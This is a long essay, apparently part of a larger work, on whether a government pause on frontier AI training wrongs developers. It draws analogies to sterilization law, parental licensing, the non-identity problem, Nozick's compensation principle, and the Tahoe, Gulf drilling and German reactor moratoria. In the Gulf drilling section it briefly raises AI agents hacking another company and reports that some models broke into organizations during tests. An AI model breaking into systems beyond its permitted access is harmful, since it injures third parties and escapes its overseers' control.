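The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) on grounds of equal standing. An Oklahoma law let courts order the sterilization of anyone convicted three times of felonies "involving moral turpitude". Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. His jury had to decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his general health. The jury said it wouldn't, and Oklahoma's highest court upheld the order five to four.

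The law exempted embezzlers, so a clerk who repeatedly took more than $20 from his employer's till could not be sterilized, while a stranger who stole the same amount three times could be. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this distinction violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and wrote that a sterilized person is "forever deprived of a basic liberty". But it made these remarks to explain why it was examining the law's categories so closely, and it declined to reconsider how far a state's powers extend. Chief Justice Stone agreed only with the result. He objected that Skinner had had no chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary, and he thought a state could sterilize people after a proper inquiry. The decision did not overturn *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case that had allowed Virginia to sterilize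 Carrie Buck as "feebleminded". According to Today in Civil Liberties History, states went on sterilizing people into the 1970s.

The Court's objection to unequal treatment and Stone's objection to the inadequate hearing would help a developer more than the remarks about basic liberty. A company can complain that a rule singles it out arbitrarily, or that it had no chance to dispute the facts, without claiming that training a model is like having a child.

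### Whether there is a separate right to create someone

Earl (2021) argues in *Against Procreative Moral Rights* that there is no distinct moral right to procreate. In his view, states that interfere with reproduction usually violate some other right, such as the right to control one's body, to do as one likes at home with consenting adults, to become a parent, or to experience pregnancy.

To test whether any objection remains, Earl imagines a woman called Jada who can't sustain a pregnancy. She wants doctors to create an embryo from her egg and donated sperm and implant it in a surrogate. The law forbids this because the procedure uses scarce medical resources and delays the adoption of orphans. Jada can still adopt, or have a child with a surrogate who supplies her own egg. Nobody has touched Jada's body or entered her home. Earl thinks the law may be bad policy but doesn't violate her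 rights.

If he is right, the developer's second premise is false, because the surgeon wronged his patient by operating on her without permission, and her decision about whether to create an agent had no special protection of its own.

Many readers will think Jada has a stronger complaint than Earl allows, because the law denies her a genetically related child for a fairly modest public benefit. But even someone who sides with Jada can reject the second premise. She wants to have and raise a child of her own, which is the interest Robertson had in mind. If she wanted to create an agent to do her accounts, few people would think a law against it took anything so important from her.

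### Changing one feature at a time

Another way to test the premise is to vary what the state does to the woman who would never have had children. The last column of the table gives the verdict that seems most natural in each case.

| What the state does | Interferes with her body? | Permanent? | Singles out a group? | Does it wrong her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilizes her without consent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, seriously |
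| Secretly gives her a contraceptive that wears off after six months | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Forbids members of her religion ever to have children | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids everyone to conceive for six months, during an epidemic that causes severe birth defects | No | No | No | Probably not |

The contraceptive wrongs her even though it wears off, so the wrong doesn't depend on permanence. The religious ban doesn't touch her body, but it wrongs her by treating people like her as inferior. The epidemic ban neither interferes with her body nor treats people like her as inferior. A couple who had been trying for a baby would have a serious complaint against it, though the danger might outweigh that complaint. A woman with no such plans could say that she dislikes being told what to do, but it is hard to see what other complaint she could have.

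A general six-month pause on training resembles the epidemic ban in all three respects. The epidemic ban doesn't seem to wrong her as much as the contraceptive does, even though both take away, for the same six months, her decision about whether to create someone. If the second premise were true, the two should wrong her about equally.

Some people will object to the epidemic ban because they think the state should not regulate conception at all. Their reason is probably that sex and family life are private. Training a model in a data center with tens of thousands of chips is not private in that sense, so their objection wouldn't extend to a pause.

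Others need permission to touch a person's body partly because the person can't replace it, whereas a company can sell all its computers, rent others and carry on as the same company. This difference weakens another argument a developer could make, that computers are to a company what a body is to a person.

### What a parent gains and a company doesn't

The other main ground is the place of parenthood in a person's life. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argue that raising a child offers goods that people can't get from anything else, including the responsibility of caring for the child and the child's spontaneous trust and affection. A company can't enjoy any of these goods if, as seems likely, it has no well-being of its own.

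Bradley and Saad make a similar point while discussing a different question. They imagine that in 2080 a company, OpenMind, builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain who is very probably conscious. To make her safe and useful, the company deceives her, erases her memories and puts her through frightening tests. They argue that this treatment wrongs her in many ways, and that OpenMind also wrongs her by creating her.

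Parents don't usually wrong their children by having them, so Bradley and Saad have to explain how OpenMind is different. They give these reasons:

- OpenMind creates Emma to use her, and has no plan to love her or make her happy for her own sake.
- It can foresee that it will harm her, mostly for other people's benefit.
- Her training lasts for what would be many thousands of years of human thought, so the harm is far greater than in an ordinary human life.
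- It may have to create and destroy many failed versions of her along the way.
- OpenMind is not a welfare subject (something whose life can go well or badly for it), so creating Emma isn't an important good in its life, as having children is for many people.
- Emma is a danger to humanity, so the usual respect for personal freedom doesn't protect the decision to create her.

They add that guarding against this danger would partly mean restricting Emma's own freedom to procreate (for instance, to copy herself). So a developer that claimed procreative liberty for itself would probably have to deny it to the agents it created.

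Bradley and Saad ask whether OpenMind wrongs Emma, not whether a regulator would wrong OpenMind by stopping it. But if creating Emma under these conditions wrongs her, OpenMind has no right to do it, and a regulator that prevents it doesn't violate OpenMind's rights.

Their reasons aren't all equally strong. Some people have children for instrumental reasons too, such as wanting an heir for the farm or a tissue donor for a sick older child. Others may criticize them, but hardly anyone thinks the state may sterilize them. So OpenMind's motives alone can't justify stopping it. The stronger reasons are the foreseeable harm to Emma, the danger to everyone else, and the fact that a company has no life of its own to enrich.

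### If the systems have no moral status

The first four reasons apply only if the AI system merits moral consideration. Nobody wrongs a spreadsheet by making it purely for use, or by deleting a hundred earlier versions. If a frontier model is more like a spreadsheet than like Emma, only the last two reasons remain, which are that the developer doesn't gain what a parent gains and that the model may be dangerous.

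The comparison with having children is much weaker if an AI system is an agent only in the thin sense that it pursues goals, without anything mattering to it. Creating such a system is closer to building a factory than to having a baby, and reproductive freedom is not at issue when the state closes a factory.

Training AI systems is more like having children if the systems have moral status, but the developer then owes them decent treatment, and its usual methods may wrong them. If they don't have moral status, the developer has no such duties, but it also has little reason to compare itself to a parent.

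A developer could answer the first half of the dilemma by saying that parents also create beings with moral status, and that we give parents more freedom because of it. But on one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parents have rights over their children only so that they can carry out their duties to them. On that view, a developer that wanted a parent's freedom would also have to accept a parent's duties and put the system's interests ahead of sales. Bradley and Saad commend Anthropic for hiring someone to work on AI welfare. They think such a welfare officer may be necessary for AI systems of this kind to have a say in how people treat them, but far from sufficient.

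Nobody knows which half of the dilemma applies. In Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 67 experts gave forecasts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The sample probably included too many people who already took the idea seriously. Even so, a regulator deciding on a pause in 2026 shouldn't be sure that the systems it stops would have had no moral status.

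Those experts also disagreed about whether companies would create digital minds on purpose or as a by-product of other work. If a company would only have created one by accident, it never decided to create a being that matters, so it would be odd for the company to object that a pause overrode that decision.

Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would mean her treatment needs a justification. One response they suggest is a global moratorium on systems more advanced than the current frontier until there is an adequate plan for both making them safe and treating them well, though they admit this may be unrealistic. Such a pause would be partly for the systems' own sake. Caviola and Saad asked about a narrower moratorium, on creating digital minds until 2040, and found mixed views that leaned slightly in favor.

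### A license to have children

The point about danger needs a qualification, because parents can be dangerous too. Some abuse or neglect their children, who had no say in who would raise them. LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, argues that the state should therefore require every parent to have a license. Society already licenses drivers and doctors, and he gives three reasons that explain why it licenses drivers:

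1. Driving can harm other people.
2. Doing it safely requires competence.
3. There is a moderately reliable way to test that competence.

LaFollette thinks parenting meets the same conditions. *Licensing Parents* (1980) also points out that the state already screens people who want to adopt. LaFollette suspects many people object to licensing because they believe parents own their children or have natural sovereignty over them. *Licensing Parents Revisited* (2010) compares parents with professionals, who need a license before they can serve clients.

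If LaFollette is right, the comparison with parents doesn't help the developer. If the state may require people to prove their competence before they raise a child, it may surely require the same of a company whose product could harm millions.

Most people reject his proposal, but many of their reasons don't apply to AI companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that enforcement may be the hardest problem. Without compulsory sterilization, the state can't stop unlicensed people from having children. It could fine them or take their children away, but that might hurt the children it meant to protect and would burden women disproportionately. A regulator can fine an unlicensed developer or cut off its computing power without doing anything comparable. Another objection, that people have a right to become parents, doesn't apply to companies because they can't be parents in the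 relevant sense.

The third condition is hard to meet for both kinds of license. Critics of parental licensing doubt that anyone can predict which people would be abusive parents. Regulators don't yet have an agreed standard for how safe a frontier model must be, and a test might miss what a model will do later.

LaFollette's argument also supports a license more directly than a pause, because a license lets competent people go ahead while a general pause stops everyone. Nobody would forbid all births for six months while psychologists worked on a better test for parents. A defender of a pause could say that it gives regulators time to design a test for developers, but the danger would have to be great enough to justify stopping careful developers along with careless ones.

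### Six months and a lifetime

Sterilization usually lasts for life, whereas a pause on AI development might last six months. But even a short delay can have permanent effects for some people. A 43-year-old woman who has been trying for a child might never have one if she had to stop for six months, though a 25-year-old would barely notice the same ban.

A developer might say it has a deadline too. If it is three months ahead of its rivals and it alone has to pause, it could be three months behind when it resumes. It might then lose its best staff and customers and never lead the industry again.

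The two losses differ in at least two ways. First, a developer that has lost its lead can still train models, raise money, hire people and perhaps catch up, but the woman can't regain her fertility. Second, a commercial lead is a position relative to other companies, so when one developer loses it, another gains it, whereas nobody gains the fertility that a woman loses.

The second difference also means that stopping everyone protects a developer far more than it protects the woman. The developer roughly keeps its place if all its rivals pause too, but making all women wait six months doesn't help the 43-year-old, because she was never competing with them.

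A start-up that goes bankrupt during a pause is more like a person permanently barred from having children, since it may never train anything again. An indefinite halt like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill is also closer to a permanent bar than a 90-day order is. But the founders can usually start or join another company when the halt ends.

It also matters how far a restriction still lets people satisfy their interest in creating someone. Sarah Conly argues that having one child satisfies the interests behind a right to procreate, so the state may sometimes limit people to one when having more would place substantial burdens on others. Many people would disagree, especially those who want a second child. But if a right to create agents worked as Conly thinks the right to procreate does, a developer that had already released several capable models would have satisfied the interests behind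 that right, and a pause would let it keep all of those models.

### The systems nobody creates

A pause doesn't wrong the AI systems it prevents from existing, even if they would have had good lives, because they never exist to be wronged. Likewise, the sterilized woman can complain on her own behalf, but not on behalf of the children she might have had, since they never exist either.

The philosopher Derek Parfit popularized a related puzzle called the *non-identity problem*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Marie is taking a drug that will cause any child she conceives now to have a withered arm. If she waits three months, she can have a child without the defect. She doesn't wait, and has a daughter, Amy. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, Sophie. Many people think Marie did something wrong, but it is hard to say whom she wronged. Amy has a life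 worth living and couldn't have had a better one, because she wouldn't have existed if Marie had waited. Sophie never exists, so she has no complaint either.

Similarly, the ban on conceiving during an epidemic wouldn't make any particular child better off. It would lead to healthier children, but they would be different children from those born without the ban.

A pause on training probably changes which systems exist in much the same way. If a pause delays training from April to October, the October model will differ from the one the developer would have trained in April, because it will have newer data, different random starting values and perhaps a new design. If these differences make it a different system, the pause wrongs neither the April model, which never exists, nor the October model, which wouldn't exist without the pause. Identity is less clear for software than for people, so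 the two models might instead count as one system that arrived late. Even then, it is hard to see how the delay would wrong it.

Bradley and Saad deny that the same reasoning excuses OpenMind. The company could say that Emma's life is good on balance and that, because safety testing was necessary, the only realistic alternative was never to create her. They reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that he once helped her get a large pay raise, and giving Emma a pleasant life overall doesn't cancel the wrong of deceiving or tormenting her. This reply works best for harm that OpenMind could have avoided once Emma existed. It still shows why a developer can wrong a system it creates, even though a regulator can't wrong one that is never created.

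Parfit and others think that solving the non-identity problem requires *impersonal* reasons, which don't depend on anyone's being worse off. On such a view, a world with fewer happy minds might be worse even though nobody in it has a complaint. That could be a reason against a very long pause if AI systems would flourish, but a weak one at present, because the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey didn't agree on whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall. It also wouldn't give the developer a complaint of its own, just as a couple who want children couldn't object to a ban by pointing out that the world would be better with more happy people.

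### What the sterilized woman does prove

The comparison still supports the developer on one point. You may wrong someone by overruling them, even if they would have decided the same way. A regulator might tell the already-pausing developer that it has nothing to complain about, since it got what it wanted, but the surgeon would be mistaken if he said the same to his patient.

This is true of companies as well as people, at least in the derivative sense in which companies can have rights. Suppose a company's board is about to approve a merger, but an official forges the directors' signatures on the agreement before they vote. The company gets the merger its board wanted, but the official has still made a decision that belonged to the board.

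As with the kidney and the duel, though, it depends on whose decision it was. Someone who already intended to do what a restriction requires doesn't lose or gain a claim to decide because of that intention, so the developer still has to show that its training run would have left other people reasonably safe.

Chief Justice Stone's objection in Skinner's case also suggests what a hearing should be about. He thought Skinner should have been able to dispute the facts that were supposed to justify sterilizing him. A developer named in an order should likewise have a chance to show that its model is safe. Showing that it had already planned to stop would be irrelevant, just as it would have been irrelevant for Skinner to say that he didn't want children.

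### Researchers instead of companies

The developer's defenders could compare its researchers, rather than the company itself, with parents. Unlike a company, a researcher has a life that can go well or badly. She may have organized it around her work for 20 years and think of a new model as the most important thing she will ever help to make. If having children matters because of its place in a person's life, perhaps helping to make the model does too.

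Restrictions on having children are a better comparison, but Earl argues that an activity's importance to someone's identity isn't enough to give them a right to it. Visiting Machu Picchu or living in a neighborhood with few houses may mean a great deal to some people. Yet the state can limit tourism at fragile ruins and require denser building without violating anyone's rights. Earl admits that this is also a problem for people who defend a right to parenthood by pointing to its special importance, although he assumes for the sake of argument that there is such a right.

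Someone defending a right to parenthood could again cite Brighouse and Swift to argue that raising a child offers goods that nothing else does. A researcher might say the same about working on frontier AI, but most of what she values in her work, such as solving hard problems with talented colleagues, is available elsewhere in science. If the pause covered only training, she could also still study existing models. She may have no other way to be the first to build a more capable system, but people don't generally have a right to be first.

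It is also unclear which researcher would be the parent. Hundreds of people may contribute to a large model, and the run might have failed if any one of several dozen of them had been missing. Philosophers who think that causing a child to exist makes someone a parent face a similar "too many parents" problem, because a child might not exist without the friend who introduced the couple. Other philosophers think the work of carrying or raising the child makes someone a parent, which would favor the staff. Still others think the parent is whoever intended to have the child and arranged for it, which for an AI model would probably be the company or its executives. A researcher also needs her employer's approval for a training run, whereas people can usually decide for themselves whether to try for a child.

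A six-month pause doesn't interfere with a researcher's body, end her career or treat her as inferior to other people. An order banning her by name from ever working on AI again would be much closer to forced sterilization, because it would be permanent and would single her out. She could have a serious complaint against such an order even if she had already decided to leave the field.

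## What the developer is owed afterwards

Whether an order was justified, or wronged the developer, doesn't settle whether the public owes the developer money. The hiker who broke into a cabin to survive a blizzard was right to do it, but most people think she should pay for the window. The man who wandered around his neighbor's flat did wrong, but he left no damage to pay for.

In April 2016, a German court refused to compensate an electricity company for a three-month shutdown of its reactors, although it thought the shutdown order was unlawful. That December, Germany's Constitutional Court found that parliament could lawfully speed up the phase-out of nuclear power, but told the government to compensate electricity companies for some of their losses.

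### Nozick's principle of compensation

A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but other people may still forbid him to drive because nobody can know this in advance. The ban costs him a lot in a society that depends on cars, since he has to pay for taxis so that everyone else can be safer. Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the people who gain the safety have to compensate him.

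Nozick doesn't think people must be compensated for every dangerous activity they are forbidden to do. If you stop a man from playing Russian roulette on you, you don't owe him anything for his lost entertainment. People who live near a factory also don't owe its owner the extra profit from a dangerous process that they won't let him use.

Nozick first separates these cases by asking whether almost everyone does the activity. Almost everyone drives, while hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on strangers. But the answer depends on how we describe the activity, because Russian roulette is also a dangerous way of having fun, and almost everyone has fun. He therefore asks whether the ban leaves someone *disadvantaged* compared with the normal situation, which is different from leaving them worse off than they would have been without it. A manufacturer who has to give up his most profitable process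 but has other profitable ones is worse off but not disadvantaged. If the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, perhaps he should be compensated.

One objection is that people either have a right to forbid an activity, in which case they needn't pay, or have no such right, in which case they should stop forbidding it. Nozick replies that they may have a right to forbid it only if they pay. They have to compensate only for the disadvantage the ban causes. A man forbidden to drive because he has epilepsy can claim his taxi fares, but not the larger sum his neighbors might have offered him to stay off the road. Nozick admits that he hasn't worked out the details of the principle.

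Frontier training seems to fall outside the duty to compensate those who are disadvantaged by a ban on a normal activity. Only a few companies do it, and a developer that has to stop can usually keep selling its existing models, like a manufacturer that loses one process but has other profitable ones. A general order that takes the unwilling developer from 100 to 90 makes it worse off, but doesn't disadvantage it in the sense that calls for compensation. The developer could describe its training runs as "research" or "using computers", which are normal activities, but those descriptions leave out the risk, as describing Russian roulette as "fun" does.

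A start-up that has nothing to sell until its first model is finished has a better case for compensation, but the strongest claims probably still belong to people rather than the company. A government that followed Nozick might help an engineer who lost her job and her visa, and leave the shareholders with their losses.

Nozick doesn't say whether someone who had already given up the activity is owed compensation. Suppose the man with epilepsy had sold his car before the ban and arranged to travel with a friend. It would be odd to pay him for taxis he doesn't take. So although Nozick measures disadvantage against the normal situation, a developer that had already paused would still have trouble showing that the order disadvantaged it.

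Under the same principle, the developer that lost 30 days because of logs from a mislabeled simulation isn't entitled to compensation just because its model was harmless. The driver's claim depends on losing something that nearly everyone else has, and a developer with other products hasn't lost anything like that. If a rival forged the logs, it should compensate the developer.

Nozick thinks the duty to pay is useful because it prevents bans that do more harm than good. If people value their extra safety less than a ban disadvantages those it stops, they won't be willing to pay enough to have one. This works less well for AI, because people all over the world would benefit from an American pause while only American taxpayers would pay for it. Those taxpayers might refuse to fund a pause that was well worth its cost.

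### The building moratorium at Lake Tahoe

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even if it has a good reason. A developer could argue that a pause takes its property by leaving its computers idle, though the closest Supreme Court case is about land.

In 1981 the regional planning agency for Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, sharply limited building because runoff was clouding the lake's famously clear water, according to CP&DR, a planning publication. The agency had missed its deadlines for a land-use plan, so it stopped development until the plan was ready, as ELR's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) explains. Its two moratoria lasted 32 months in total. Several hundred landowners sued, and the case lasted 18 years.

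The landowners relied on *Lucas*, a 1992 case which held that a rule depriving land of all economically beneficial use is automatically a taking, unless existing law, such as nuisance law, already prohibited that use. They argued that their land had had no such use for 32 months. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Stevens wrote that courts should consider the property over its whole life, and that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. He also feared that having to pay for every delay would push officials into hasty decisions. He treated the length of a delay as only one factor, though he thought a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

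Instead of an automatic rule, the Court endorsed a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York City's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The test considers:

- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested
- what kind of government action it is (physically occupying property counts for more than restricting its use).

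The Tahoe landowners had not pursued a claim under this test, so the Court did not decide whether they would have won one.

Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented. He accepted that owners must tolerate ordinary delays, because property rights "are enjoyed under an implied limitation", as he wrote in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III* (Rehnquist, 2002). But he counted the delay as nearly six years, since building stayed blocked after the two moratoria ended, and thought that was far too long to be ordinary.

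A six-month pause on training would probably not be a taking under either the *Lucas* rule or the *Penn Central* test. A developer could still use its computers to serve customers, and investors in companies like Anthropic knew that regulation might interrupt training. The developer that was already pausing would have the weakest *Penn Central* claim, because the order would cause it no financial loss. The Sanders–Casar pause would be easier to challenge. Like the Tahoe moratoria, it would last until officials had written their rules, and if that took three years, a court might be more willing to find a taking.

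### The drilling moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico

A developer may care more about getting back to work than about money. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling new deepwater wells. The order also halted work on 33 wells that already had permits. Hornbeck, whose vessels supply offshore rigs, sued along with several other service companies. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, less than four weeks after it began.

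In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana concluded that the government could suspend dangerous drilling but had not explained why it needed to suspend so much. Judge Feldman questioned whether one unsafe rig showed that all rigs were dangerous. The government's safety report discussed the difficulties of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium applied below 500. The government did not seem to have considered stopping individual rigs until they met new safety rules. The report's summary also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of them publicly disagreed with it.

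AI developers could ask something similar. If OpenAI's agents hack another company and a regulator responds by pausing every developer, the regulator should explain why it thinks the other developers' systems share the problem. That might be easier than it was for oil rigs, because Anthropic's models have also broken into other organizations during tests.

The companies won an injunction, not damages, which required them to show irreparable harm, usually a loss that money can't compensate for later. Feldman thought they qualified because they were losing contracts and would continue to lose business. The statute they relied on lets courts overturn officials' decisions but not award damages, so a company can prove that an order was unlawful and still have to bear whatever it lost before the judge acted.

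Their victory was also provisional. Feldman found only that they were likely to win. Salazar issued a new moratorium on 12 July and withdrew the first, so the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit declined to rule on whether Feldman had been right.

### Germany's three-month reactor shutdown

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, German states ordered energy companies to keep the country's seven oldest operating reactors offline for three months. One of the companies, RWE, obeyed the order for its plant at Biblis, in Hesse, but challenged it in court. In 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful.

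In *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*, Wieland sets out the court's reasons. The state ministry hadn't given RWE a hearing. It had pointed to events in Japan without showing that Biblis had become more dangerous, and it had adopted the federal government's decision instead of making its own. It also hadn't considered whether a shutdown was proportionate. Wieland thought these mistakes were so obvious that the state owed RWE damages.

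Another company, EnBW, also shut down its reactors but did not challenge the order, and even declared that it wouldn't, according to Enerdata's *German court dismesses EnBW's claims over 2011 nuclear plant closure*. After RWE's success, EnBW claimed €261 million. *EnBW* (Lang and Lang, 2016) describes why a court in Bonn rejected the claim. The court thought the order was unlawful, but under German law a company can't accept an unlawful order and claim compensation later. If EnBW had sued at once, the order would have been suspended and the reactors could have kept running. The court did not accept EnBW's worries about its image and its customers as an excuse for not suing.

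A Hanover court rejected E.ON's €382 million claim for the same reason. E.ON had argued that even if it had sued immediately, its plants would have been offline long enough to cause similar losses (DW, *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*, 2016).

The rule is hard on companies that cooperate in an emergency. A company that went to court to keep an old reactor running in the week after Fukushima would have looked reckless, and so might an AI developer that fought a pause in the week after a serious accident. But it seems fair to expect a company to challenge the order when a judge could prevent the whole loss within days, and less fair if the order stays in force during the challenge.

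Parliament then passed a law closing the reactors permanently and ending nuclear power by 2022. The Constitutional Court mostly upheld this law in December 2016. *Court backs damage claims over German nuclear exit* (Oeder, 2016) reports that the judges said parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to leave nuclear power faster, and that the law did not expropriate the companies. But the law had violated some of their property rights, which entitled them to seek limited damages (Steitz and Eckert, 2016, *German utilities set for compensation after court win on nuclear*). The companies held unused electricity allowances from an earlier agreement, and some had invested after parliament extended the reactors' lives in 2010, only months before it reversed that decision.

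So the government owed the companies something because of what it had led them to expect. An AI developer could have a similar claim if the government licensed a training run in January, let the company buy the chips for it, and then banned the run in March. A developer that received no such assurance has a weaker claim.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

Biblis B, one of RWE's two reactors at Biblis, was already offline for scheduled maintenance when the order arrived, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. The maintenance lasted until 18 June 2011, just as the three-month order was due to end. Becker (2013) concluded in *Editorial* that the order probably cost RWE no revenue from that reactor.

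The Biblis B reactor is a real case comparable to that of a developer that had already paused. The order was unlawful, but the reactor would have earned nothing without it. RWE could perhaps have replied that nobody hurries to finish maintenance on a reactor they aren't allowed to restart. Becker, a lawyer who had taken part in earlier disputes about the plant, was not neutral either. A court would need the original maintenance schedule, as it would need a developer's board minutes in a dispute over an AI pause.

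After politicians had agreed on the moratorium, EnBW reportedly said it would shut one of its reactors voluntarily. That doesn't show it would have closed the reactor without government action.

Under German law, someone who smashes a window that a storm would have broken the next day usually still has to pay for it. But a claim for lost profit depends on what the claimant would have earned, so the claim can fail if the company had itself planned to stop the work. Claims about paused training would mostly be for lost profit.

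Under the doctrine of *lawful alternative conduct*, a defendant can avoid paying damages by showing that obeying the law would have caused the same loss. Suppose a surgeon operates without properly explaining the risks, and the patient suffers a complication. The surgeon may avoid liability by showing that the patient would have agreed to the operation if properly informed. The patient can counter this by showing that a proper explanation would have left him with a real dilemma about whether to agree.

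The defendant has to prove that it would have acted lawfully, not merely that it could have. Courts also ask whether accepting the excuse would defeat the purpose of the rule the defendant broke. A regulator that skipped a hearing might escape damages if it could prove the hearing would have led to the same order. But if it could skip every hearing and say afterward that the result would have been the same, the right to a hearing would be worth little.

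Hesse couldn't have relied on the missing hearing alone, because the court also found that the ministry's reasons did not justify a shutdown. Becker thought a better reason was that old reactors were poorly protected against terrorists crashing an airliner into them. Studies had examined this danger by 2002, and a federal court had taken it seriously in 2008, but the order didn't mention it. If Becker was right, Hesse could have issued a lawful order, but it would still have had to prove that it would have done so. Its omission of such an obvious reason suggests that it would not have.

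### One dollar and one pound

English and American courts sometimes award *nominal damages*, a token sum that recognizes a violation of someone's rights when there is no loss to repay. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), two Chicago students had been suspended from school without a proper hearing. The US Supreme Court held that if their schools would have suspended them even after a proper hearing, they couldn't recover damages for the suspensions. They were still entitled to up to one dollar for the missed hearing.

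The British government kept Walumba Lumba, a foreign prisoner, locked up after his sentence ended while it tried to deport him. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court ruled that his detention was unlawful because officials had followed a secret policy that conflicted with the published one. But they would have detained him under the published policy too, so the court awarded him one pound.

An AI developer subject to a redundant but unlawful order has a similar complaint, though it might not get even the dollar. The students sued local officials, whereas the US federal government pays damages only where it has agreed to be sued for them. German courts don't generally award token sums either, but they can formally declare an order unlawful even after it has expired, as the Hesse court did for RWE.

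### Using court decisions to judge a moral complaint

These cases show that courts in several countries distinguish a violation from a loss. That gives some support to the view that a developer can be wronged without being harmed. But courts also have practical reasons to award a token sum, such as discouraging officials from breaking the rules, so the awards don't prove the view.

Losing in court is poor evidence that a company has no moral complaint. EnBW lost because it sued too late, which is irrelevant to whether Baden-Württemberg treated it fairly in March 2011. The Tahoe landowners lost partly because a different rule would have been expensive for planners across the country. The same baseless order might lead to a token payment in London, a declaration in Germany and nothing in Washington, but it would be strange if it wronged the developer more in one place than in another.

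Winning in court is also imperfect evidence that a company was wronged. Feldman's decision suggests that the government hadn't justified its moratorium, not that the 33 wells were safe. People judging the moral question can make more use of the facts that courts uncover than of the ruling, such as when maintenance was due to finish or what outside experts really thought. They can then apply their own view of what the company had a right to do.

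### What each developer could claim

Suppose an order stops one developer from training for six months while its rivals continue. If we ignore accidents, the unwilling developer loses 30 points, or 5 a month, as before. The conditional developer would have trained too, since its rivals did. The table applies the rules above, assuming that each developer challenged the order promptly and that the government can be made to pay.

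| The order | Unwilling | Already pausing | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, with no earlier promises to the developer | Probably nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Unlawful for lack of a hearing that would have changed nothing | Token sum | Token sum | Token sum |
| Unlawful, but the regulator would otherwise have lawfully ordered three months | 15 points | Token sum | 15 points |
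| Unlawful, with no lawful alternative | 30 points | Token sum | 30 points |

A regulator might try to reduce the 30 points to 25, because the pause also cut the developer's own expected accident losses by 5. That drop in expected losses would be hard to prove in court, especially if no accident happened.

If a baseless order stopped everyone, the unwilling and conditional developers could claim only 10 points each. The developer that was already pausing wouldn't have to hand over its gain of 20, just as you owe nothing to a stranger who paints your fence without asking.

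The developer that was already pausing may have lost something smaller in either case. If the order bound only this developer, the lost option to resume early was worth an expected 1.5 points in the earlier example. A court that compensates only losses that were more likely than not would award nothing, while one that compensates lost chances might award the 1.5 points.

The company may also have lost recognition for stopping voluntarily. Money is an awkward remedy for that, because the company would have to persuade a court that its reputation for restraint had a monetary value. The regulator could instead publish a correction stating that the order was baseless and that the company had already stopped on 1 April.
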